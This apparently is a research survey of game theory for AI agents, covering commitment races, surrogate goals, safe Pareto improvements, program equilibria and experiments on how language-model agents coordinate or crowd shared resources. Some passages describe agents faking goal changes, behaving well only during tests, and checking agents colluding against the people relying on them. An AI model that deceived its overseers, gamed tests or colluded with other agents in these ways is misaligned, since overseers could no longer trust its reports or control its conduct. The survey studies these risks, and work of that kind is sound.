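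One proposal is to make commitments conditional. The responder could commit to reject anything under 4 unless the proposer has already bound itself. This prevents the collision, but a proposer that learns of the exception will bind itself to keep 9, and the responder will accept 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same difficulty for two AIs that each consider locking a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but may decide not to make that promise because the other would exploit it. Agents that can read each other's code can use more refined conditions.

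An agent can also wait until it knows more. Clifton's agenda suggests that a rational agent may hesitate to bind itself if it suspects that its model of the situation is wrong. Kokotajlo agrees that agents will weigh this but thinks the pressure to be early will still make them commit too soon. Each agent gains by committing slightly before the others, even though they would all be better off if they all waited.

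*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and dropped it. The author's remaining, more modest hope is that the proposed method would keep a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

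Others reply that a sensible agent refuses to reward threats, so nobody gains by threatening it. This works better when many agents do it. Suppose the proposer can't tell which responders reject offers under 4. An offer of 1 earns it 9 from each responder that accepts, while an offer of 4 always earns it 6. Once more than a third of responders reject low offers, the proposer earns the most by offering everyone 4. The responders that would have accepted 1 then get 4 as well, without having taken any risk, so each responder has some reason to let others do the rejecting.

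Refusing to reward threats doesn't help against a proposer that has already bound itself, and the refusing agent must be able to tell a threat from hard bargaining. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask how an opponent who won't settle for less than $80 out of $100 differs from one who asks for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. Two agents that both refuse to reward threats can still fight if they disagree about which demands are threats, as in Kokotajlo's example.

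### Rewriting a utility function

Miller and colleagues' main argument is about an agent's *utility function*, a complete statement of what the agent cares about. An agent normally has reason to keep its utility function unchanged, like the coffee-fetching agent in the older argument.

The exception is when other agents would treat the agent better after the change. Miller and colleagues give three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its current utility function if it changes that function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of the function.

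Sometimes an agent has to change its goal rather than just act as if it had, because the others respond to the goal itself. In the ten-unit game, a responder that only announces it will reject 3 still prefers 3 to nothing when the offer comes, and the proposer knows this. Similarly, an agent that promises a reward for help has no reason to give it once it has the help, so nobody helps. An agent that has visibly made itself dislike breaking its word can get the help.

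However, an agent would not want to make itself honest in every situation. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. The agent loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An agent that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak castle, and it loses 5 on average. An agent that everyone knows can lie loses only 2, because attackers learn nothing from what it says.

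Changing its goals can also lead an agent to outcomes that its original goal would have rejected. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between a paperclip maximiser, which wants only as many paperclips as possible, and a thumbtack maximiser. Each adopts both goals in equal measure. A stronger agent then threatens war unless they both come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has now come to hate paperclips through two changes it accepted voluntarily. It could have protected itself with a clause refusing any later change that its original goal would reject, but an ally would then trust it less.

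### When competition is fierce

Miller and colleagues then consider many agents competing for resources they need to survive. The agents all have the same technology and do not agree to limit the competition, and slightly weaker competitors die. Suppose each agent gives a fraction *p* of its utility function to influencing others, for example by caring about loyalty to allies, and the rest to its original goals. If a higher *p* always brings in more resources, any agent with a lower *p* than its rivals dies, and *p* rises towards 1. The survivors could end up with almost the same utility function.

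They stress that this is only a possibility. The agents might agree to cap *p*, but each could then cheat by making a change that only one neighbour can see. There may also be no single best function. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two can persist. Similar goals would not guarantee peace either, because agents that all want to survive and gather resources want the same scarce things.

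The argument depends heavily on the assumption that agents gain more resources by giving more weight to loyalty. Whether they do depends on what others can observe. If others see only behaviour, competition rewards agents that appear loyal. An agent would do even better by convincing others that it had changed its goal when it hadn't, or by hiding a program that later restores the old goal. Miller and colleagues recognise both dangers and expect agents to search hard for evidence that is difficult to fake. They suggest that agents could show their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only the utility function. They also expect an agent's actions to reveal its goals.

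These suggestions suit an agent whose goals are written down somewhere in its code. In a language model, whatever goals exist are implicit in the weights, so a rival who saw the weights would not see the goals. The rival could read the model's system prompt, but the model might not follow it. The rival could also test the model, but an agent that expects tests can behave well during them. A commitment to reject low offers is especially hard to confirm from past behaviour, because when it works best, nobody makes a low offer and there are no refusals to observe. For now, an outside mechanism such as a contract or a locked payment seems a more believable way for such an agent to bind itself than changing its own goals.

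### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, so a very clever agent and a dim one could each have nearly any goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which more or less any such combination is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which more or less any combination is possible in at least one environment.

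If Miller and colleagues' argument works, it counts against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis. A more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better and so change its goals differently, which would make its goals depend partly on its intelligence. The argument doesn't refute the weak version, because an agent far stronger than all others wouldn't need to please them and could keep a goal such as making paperclips. Bostrom's phrase "in principle" fits the weak version better, so most of his point still holds. The argument gives no reason to expect intelligent agents to become kind, and Miller and colleagues say that it does not weaken the case for worrying about advanced AI.

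### Surrogate goals

In one example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies publicly makes itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies who want to hurt it will make them. Those paperclips still count as a success under its original goal. Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, are a gentler form of the same idea.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain them with two business rivals. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers. A surrogate goal changes this in the following steps:

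1. Bob gives his agent an extra goal, which is to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as about $100 of hostile advertising.
2. Alice learns of the goal and believes it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 instead. This costs her the same as the advertisements would and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

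Alice's bargaining position is as strong as before, so she has no reason to resist the arrangement, whereas she would have one if the agent committed never to give in. For the same reason, Bob's agent will surrender the market just as often as before. If the two threats are equal, Alice also has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that a slightly cheaper threat against it works equally well.

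Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money (the surrogate threat), and compared how often a model gave in to each. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less inclined to give in.

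The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to a threat, the method changed the model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and some of them initially refused every threat or gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing them. More importantly, the experiment had no agent in Alice's role, so it measured how the target responded but not whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

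### Agreements that are safe however the game goes

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents therefore don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would happen without the change.

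*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5, so neither will accept a coin toss over who swerves, which is worth only 3 to each. The second player can also choose Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player never chooses it, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. But Concede produces a total of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken totals more than 6.

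The players can use that extra value by agreeing to play a "token" game first. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two answers determine what they must do in the real game and who must pay whom. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
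|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the last column is half the original plus 2.5. This changes only the units and the zero point, so a player that calculates should make the same choice as before. No outcome is worse for either player, and a player that was confident of getting 5 still gets 5.

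Reducing the loss from a crash would not be enough. In the original game's equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six and expects a payoff of about 2.7. If each player lost 2 in a crash instead of 9 and nothing else changed, each would dare two times in five. They would crash in 16 per cent of games instead of about 3 per cent, and each would expect only 2.2. In the same kind of equilibrium in the token game, they still dare one time in six, and each expects about 3.8.

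The argument therefore depends on agents playing two games with the same structure in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for ideal players but less certain for language models. In the supply-chain negotiations described earlier, two smaller models divided the gains differently when the amount at stake changed.

Simulated conflict applies the same idea to fighting. In an example from Clifton, two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, one side would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the stronger side and 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the weaker. If they let a simulator they both trust decide who gets the territory, the expected values are 7 and 3. The losing side must keep its promise not to fight for real. Both sides must also bargain beforehand as though failure would still mean war. Otherwise,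 the less destructive simulation will encourage them to demand more, as the milder crash did in Chicken.

### When an agent would refuse

An agent can refuse a safe Pareto improvement even though it would gain if everyone took part and bargained as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda discusses three reasons. Other participants may raise their demands because conflict has become less harmful. Agents that stay out may bargain harder against those known to take part. And the participants may each insist on a different improvement, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

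An agent can address the first problem by taking part only if the other side would make the same demands if the agent stayed out. This leaves a loophole, because the other side might demand 60 per cent whether or not the agent takes part, but only because it expected conflict to do little harm when it chose that figure. If it had known that the agent would stay out, it might have demanded 50. Researchers disagree about whether the agent should also insist on ruling this out.

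DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study renegotiation. The agents keep their original demands. If these clash, each agent proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Suppose A demands half of the influence over a successor system, and B demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation, they can still struggle for control without B setting off the device.

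Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part in renegotiation, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. The agents must commit independently of one another, must not expect those who stay out to punish those who take part, and must be able to verify how each would have acted if the other had chosen differently. The last assumption seems especially hard for language-model agents to meet, because it concerns choices they never made. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how far the result depends on each assumption.

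The Center expects advanced AI systems to use such agreements by default but doesn't consider this certain, because an earlier decision could rule them out. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then cut the AI off from everyone who could approve the change, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. An agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it fixes its demands first, the other side may suspect that it chose them with the surrogate in mind, since after adopting the surrogate it no longer risks anything it originally cared about by refusing.

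## What changes when agents can read or predict each other's reasoning?

Several of the agreements above work only if each agent can check how the other would have acted in a different situation. Two short programs could check this by reading each other's code. Game theorists study this idealised case as a *program game*, in which each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and chooses the player's action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with developing it formally in 2004.

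### Cooperating only with an identical program

Suppose the tram agents decide only once whether to do their share of the upkeep, so neither can punish the other next month. As before, each gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk, and a lone shirker gets 5 while the other gets 0. If they can't see each other's code, both shirk.

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's code with its own. It works if the two are identical and shirks otherwise. When both owners submit this program, each gets 3. An owner who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other owner's program then shirks, so neither has a reason to switch.

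The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives similar examples in a podcast interview, AXRP episode *49* (2026). One program might contain an extra space, or state the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two firms that write their programs separately will almost never produce identical text.

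Looser checks of a program's code are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words but defected.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will work when the two meet. It works if it finds a proof and shirks if it doesn't. No other program can exploit it, provided its proof system proves only true statements, because it works only when the other will work too.

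It is less obvious what happens when two copies of this program meet. Each has to prove something about the other, which is trying to prove something about it, so they might seem bound to fail and shirk. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they succeed. In plain words, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs work":

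1. Suppose the system can prove that both programs work.
2. Each program's search would then find a proof that the other works, so each would work, and the statement would be true.
3. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can show that the statement would be true if it could prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof, and both work.

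The theorem is surprising because a proof system cannot generally show that whatever it proves is true. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Critch showed that the argument still holds when each program checks only proofs up to a sufficiently large length. The two programs can have different limits.

The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. Suppose a more trusting program works unless it can prove that the other will shirk. Two copies of it both shirk, by the same argument with the actions swapped. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when the trusting program meets the cautious one and both have the same limit on proof length. Swapping "work" and "shirk" turns each program into the other, so they must choose different actions. The cautious program never works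 while its opponent shirks, so it shirks and gets 5, while the trusting program works and gets 0.

### Simulating the other program

A program could avoid proofs by simulating the other program and copying what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

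Suppose both owners submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's program will probably run B's, which will probably run A's again, and so on. Each time, there is a 5 per cent chance that the current program chooses to work without running the other, which ends the chain. Each earlier program then copies the choice of the one it ran, so both agents work.

Let L be the average number of programs in the chain. The first always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind:

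L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, so L = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average and more than 100 only about 0.6 per cent of the time. An opponent that always shirks gets 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so its owner would do better to submit a program that works instead of shirking. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the shirker's average to 1.04, but it lengthens the chain to 100 programs on average, which takes longer to run. Oesterheld compares the design to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

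The design has trouble with more than two players, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With three players, each program simulates two others, each of which may start two more simulations. If ε is below one half, the number of simulations tends to grow, and they may never finish. Di Giovanni and Clifton developed a version that finishes and also works when players have private information.

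Separately built agents can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". This is easy to prove about the ε program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so both programs cooperate.

Both kinds of program also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn them 5 instead of 3. A program that maximised its payoff against each opponent would defect. A stricter proof-based program can also defect here, by cooperating only with opponents that it can prove would almost certainly defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld isn't sure that defecting is wise, because the unconditional cooperator may be a test. Its owner might choose at random between submitting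 it and submitting another program that cooperates only with those that would have cooperated with the unconditional cooperator.

### Cooperating with a twin

Two agents may have a reason to cooperate even if neither can read the other's code. In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they are equally rational should expect to reach the same conclusion. They should therefore cooperate, he reasoned, because they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers mutual cooperation. He called this *superrationality*. It is hard to judge how alike two people are, but computer programs are often copied exactly.

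The argument also applies to agents that are only similar. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability *p*, whatever A chooses. Working is then worth 3*p* to A, and shirking is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Working is at least as good as shirking if *p* is at least 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

A causal decision theorist objects that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. On this view, A's choice to work is evidence that B will work too, but it doesn't cause B to work. If B works with probability *q*, A gets 3*q* by working and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* by shirking, so shirking is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is.

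Defenders of superrationality reply that the objection relies on outcomes that cannot happen. If A and B run the same deterministic program on the same input, one cannot work while the other shirks, so on this view A's choice settles what both do. Defenders also point out that two agents who reason this way get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist can answer that the game rewards a mistake, and that someone choosing the program for both copies in advance would have causal reasons to make it cooperate. The dispute in this game is therefore about agents that have not committed themselves beforehand.

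The reply is strong for exact copies with identical inputs, but weaker for agents that are merely similar. For example, suppose A and B run on the same language model, and A notices that it is inclined to shirk because of a line in its prompt. A's choice is then evidence about the effect of that line, but little evidence about B, whose prompt may be different.

Similarity can also matter in a way that a causal theorist would accept. Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier model in which two programs each receive a single number measuring how similar they are, and use it to choose how often to cooperate. An owner who switches to a less cooperative program may change the number the other program receives, and so lose the other program's cooperation. Similarity helps only when the agents gain by acting alike, so it doesn't help copies that need to choose different things.

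### Stable agreements can still be unfair

Program games have many equilibria. In the interview, Oesterheld describes one in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always does. Each program defects if the other isn't the one it expects. In the tram example, if A is the first player, A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B's owner wouldn't gain by switching to another program, because A would then defect and B would get at most 1. This holds as long as A works at least a third of the time. In general, programs can sustain almost any outcome that both players prefer to mutual shirking, and mutual shirking remains an equilibrium too.

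Transparency therefore lets agents trust each other to keep an agreement, but they still have to settle which agreement to make. Two programs that insist on different divisions will both shirk, like the agents whose principles of fairness clashed. A commitment race also arises if one owner can publish its program first and refuse to change it.

### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents will usually know less about one another than these programs do. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight programs that received only a probability for each program they might be facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with. The researchers varied how much a signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity, from not at all to completely. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

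Cooperation appeared abruptly. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal reflected how programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed a signal that removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The figures depend on the eight programs, but they suggest that agents may not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. But the study was partly about AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, and cooperation between them would be collusion against the people relying on them.

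The kind of information an agent can learn about another matters, as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without transparency. Tests, for example, deter an agent only if it can't tell them apart from real situations.

### Language models that read and write programs

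Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategic code. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate. It was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that involve chance were harder for the models to predict.

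This is good evidence that models can follow the logic of such programs and aren't just recognising famous names. But it is much easier to predict how a program treats one that always cooperates than how it treats one that reads it.

In a second experiment, agents running on the Kimi K2 model wrote Python programs to play for them. In each of ten stages, the programs played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a version of the Coin Game. Each program received its opponent's code as it ran, and between stages the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

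The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, they did so much less and relied more on how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents told to deceive tried more tricks but did not do much better than their opponents. The agents told to play fair lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

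Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of fair agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones, so readable code did not consistently favour honest agents. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of transparency itself, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading any code.

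The agents in this experiment were readable only because they had handed their decisions to short programs. A language model's weights don't reveal its strategy in this way. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such models, and hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will help close it.

For now, an agent that wants others to trust it could write a program for a particular decision, such as releasing a payment on delivery, and let them read it. The other side would also need assurance that this program controls the payment. Owners may have reasons to keep such programs private. Trading firms hide their code from competitors, and a buyer would have trouble bargaining if the seller could read its maximum price in the program.

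Many current agents run on the same model, so they come closer to meeting the conditions for cooperation based on similarity. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This looks like self-sacrificing cooperation, but the agents shared a goal, so they may not have faced a prisoner's dilemma, and their behaviour doesn't show that they cooperated because they recognised one another as copies.

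## How do similar agents coordinate, and why do they crowd into the same choice?

Copies of one program may have reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can expect the other to do what it does. But this similarity makes it harder for them to coordinate when they need to do different things. For example, if two copies need to use different servers, each will find the same reasons for choosing the first server.

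### Settling on the same choice

Suppose two agents each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Every matching pair is an equilibrium and earns the same prize, so calculating payoffs gives an agent no reason to prefer one number to another. Two agents that choose at random match one time in a hundred. People do much better, because many of them say 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*. It stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and each player expects the other to notice it too.

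The stag hunt has two equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, which is better for both, or both hunt rabbits, which is safer. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, as before, but a rabbit is now worth 2 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter should then go for the stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to join in, so a hunter who thinks the odds are even should hunt rabbits.

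Coordination is harder in larger groups. Suppose catching the stag takes ten hunters, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of turning up. The chance that a given hunter's nine partners all come is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent, so each hunter does best to take a rabbit even though everyone is reliable. Ten copies of one program are better off if their lapses have a common cause, because they then all come or all stay away, and the chance that the nine partners come is 95 per cent.

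Copies of the same model can still settle on the worse equilibrium. In a stag hunt, a cautious model will hunt rabbits and so will its copies, and each will correctly predict what the others do.

### What stands out to a language model

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination tasks. Most of the 28 questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as the partner. The score was the number of options multiplied by the chance that two randomly drawn players had chosen the same one. Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement on a list of five options scores 5.

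The models' lead over people was clearest when they were only told to pick, and so had no reason to match anyone. The lead narrowed when the task was to match, and in Nottingham people did better than the main group of seven models from three families.

| Nottingham questions | Told to pick | Told to match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.14 |

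People agreed much more when they tried to, but the models agreed nearly as much when they weren't trying as when they were. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from being alike, and little from thinking about the partner. Models from the same family also agreed more than models from different families.

Models sometimes pick out features that most people would not notice. When people tried to match each other's answers by choosing from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. From a list of days and times, people chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to think as someone from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night too. This kind of prompt raised their overall score to the human level or above.

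More reasoning did not help. Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort, and the highest level sometimes lowered its score. The model often wrote a long argument and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option, which was useless because the researchers had shuffled the list. At high effort, with the Nottingham prompt, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league, instead of 2000. This makes sense if the difficulty is guessing what the other player finds obvious. An agent that thinks for longer finds more reasons to pick one option over another, and its partner may not find the same ones.

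Model size did help in another game, the Bargaining Table. Two players see disks of different values on a board and, without talking, each decide which player should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When two OpenAI models were each paired with students' recorded choices, the smaller model and its partner earned a total of about 47 points, and the larger model and its partner earned about 61. Almost all of the extra points went to the human partner. Two students together earned about 51, so the larger model coordinated with people better than people did with one another. A program that gave each disk to the nearest player earned even more, about 66. More reasoning again made little difference.

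### When agents need to choose differently

Suppose ten agents share a system with five slots. In each round, every agent either asks for a slot or stays away. If more than five ask, the system overloads and nobody gets one. The economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem in 1994, using a bar called El Farol that people enjoy only when it isn't too full. If everyone predicts an empty bar, everyone goes and the bar is full, so any forecast they all share turns out wrong.

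Ten identical deterministic agents with the same information will all ask or all stay away, and either way nobody uses a slot. They do better if each chooses at random. If each asks with probability one half, at most five ask in 638 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, so they avoid overload in about 62 per cent of rounds.

| How the ten agents choose | Rounds without overload | Slots used per round, on average |
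|---|---|---|
| All ask | 0% | 0 |
| All stay away | 100% | 0 |
| Each asks with probability 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 |
| Each asks with probability 0.4 | 83% | 2.9 |
| Two groups of five take turns | 100% | 5 |

No other shared probability does noticeably better than 0.4, so independent random choice wastes at least two slots in five. A rule that assigns turns wastes none and is also an equilibrium, because an agent that broke it would send a sixth request, overload the system and get nothing. But the rule works only if the agents have something to distinguish them, such as a number or a name, and all use the same rule. Agents that cannot talk would need a focal point to settle on one, and this need for something shared in advance is one argument for conventions.

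### Competing for a limited resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested language models on a small version of this problem. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents chose whether to request a shared resource that could serve one or two of them. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were AI systems. They knew the capacity and how many agents had requested the resource in recent rounds. An agent scored +1 for requesting the resource when it was not overloaded or for staying away when it was, and −1 otherwise. Most agents' prompts also included a short personality description, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse".

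With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent. Four agents choosing by coin toss would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

Agents told to maximise their own scores would find the coin hard to match. If each of the others asks about 65 per cent of the time, an agent scores equally well by asking or staying away, so all four asking at that rate is an equilibrium. They would then overload the system in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did roughly as well as agents at this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. That comparison is uncertain because the 43 runs varied several things at once, including the personalities, and Mori and Johnson say these may account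 for part of the difference.

The agents are also described as forming "tribes". These are groups that a statistical method found by sorting 154 agents by their behaviour; the agents had no way to form alliances. Nearly half the agents asked in about 85 per cent of rounds and seldom got anything. About a quarter asked in only 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest spells without success averaged more than 70 rounds. The rest asked a little more than half the time and did best. The personality descriptions explain much of this. Groups of three optimists sharing one slot overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds, while groups of three risk-averse agents did so in 25 per cent.

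Mori and Johnson's explanation is that similar agents move together. If *N* agents each ask with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of the number that ask is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

For the ten agents above, with *p* at one half, the variance is 2.5 when they choose independently and 25 when they always make the same choice. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the variance to 7, which makes large crowds far more common.

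The formula is right, but it doesn't seem to explain the optimists. By Mori and Johnson's own measure, the three agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents that each ask 80 per cent of the time would overload a single slot in about 90 per cent of rounds, which is close to what happened. The optimists failed because they were all strongly inclined to ask, which was enough to overload the slot without synchrony. Adding a little randomness to each agent's choice would therefore not help much, because it breaks up synchrony but doesn't much reduce a shared inclination.

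### Nine agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) separates these causes more cleanly, with a larger set of experiments and newer models. In these experiments, agents sent jobs to two servers. In one test, server A could take six jobs per round and server B could take two. The 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents finished their jobs sooner when they couldn't see the request counts.

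The main test removed any chance of reacting to one another. Nine agents had one decision left before their deadline, and each saw the same evidence that A, which had been out of service, was working again. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the servers complete

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

jobs. If all nine choose A, six jobs get done and B stands idle, while a split of seven and two completes eight. The best that nine agents can expect from independent random choices is 7.40, when each chooses A about 74 per cent of the time. It is not an equilibrium for all to choose A, since each agent then has a six-in-nine chance of success and could have made certain of it by switching to B alone.

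Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned towards the smaller server and completed 4.88. The agents could not see one another's choices, so they crowded together because all nine had the same inclination, not because they were following one another. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing did not fix the crowding. In an earlier study by the same team, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that were warned about other drivers all adjusted in the same way, and the congestion persisted.

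Ezaki and colleagues then added an unexplained number between 0 and 1 to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The two conditions used the same set of prompts overall, so only the grouping differed. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
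| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
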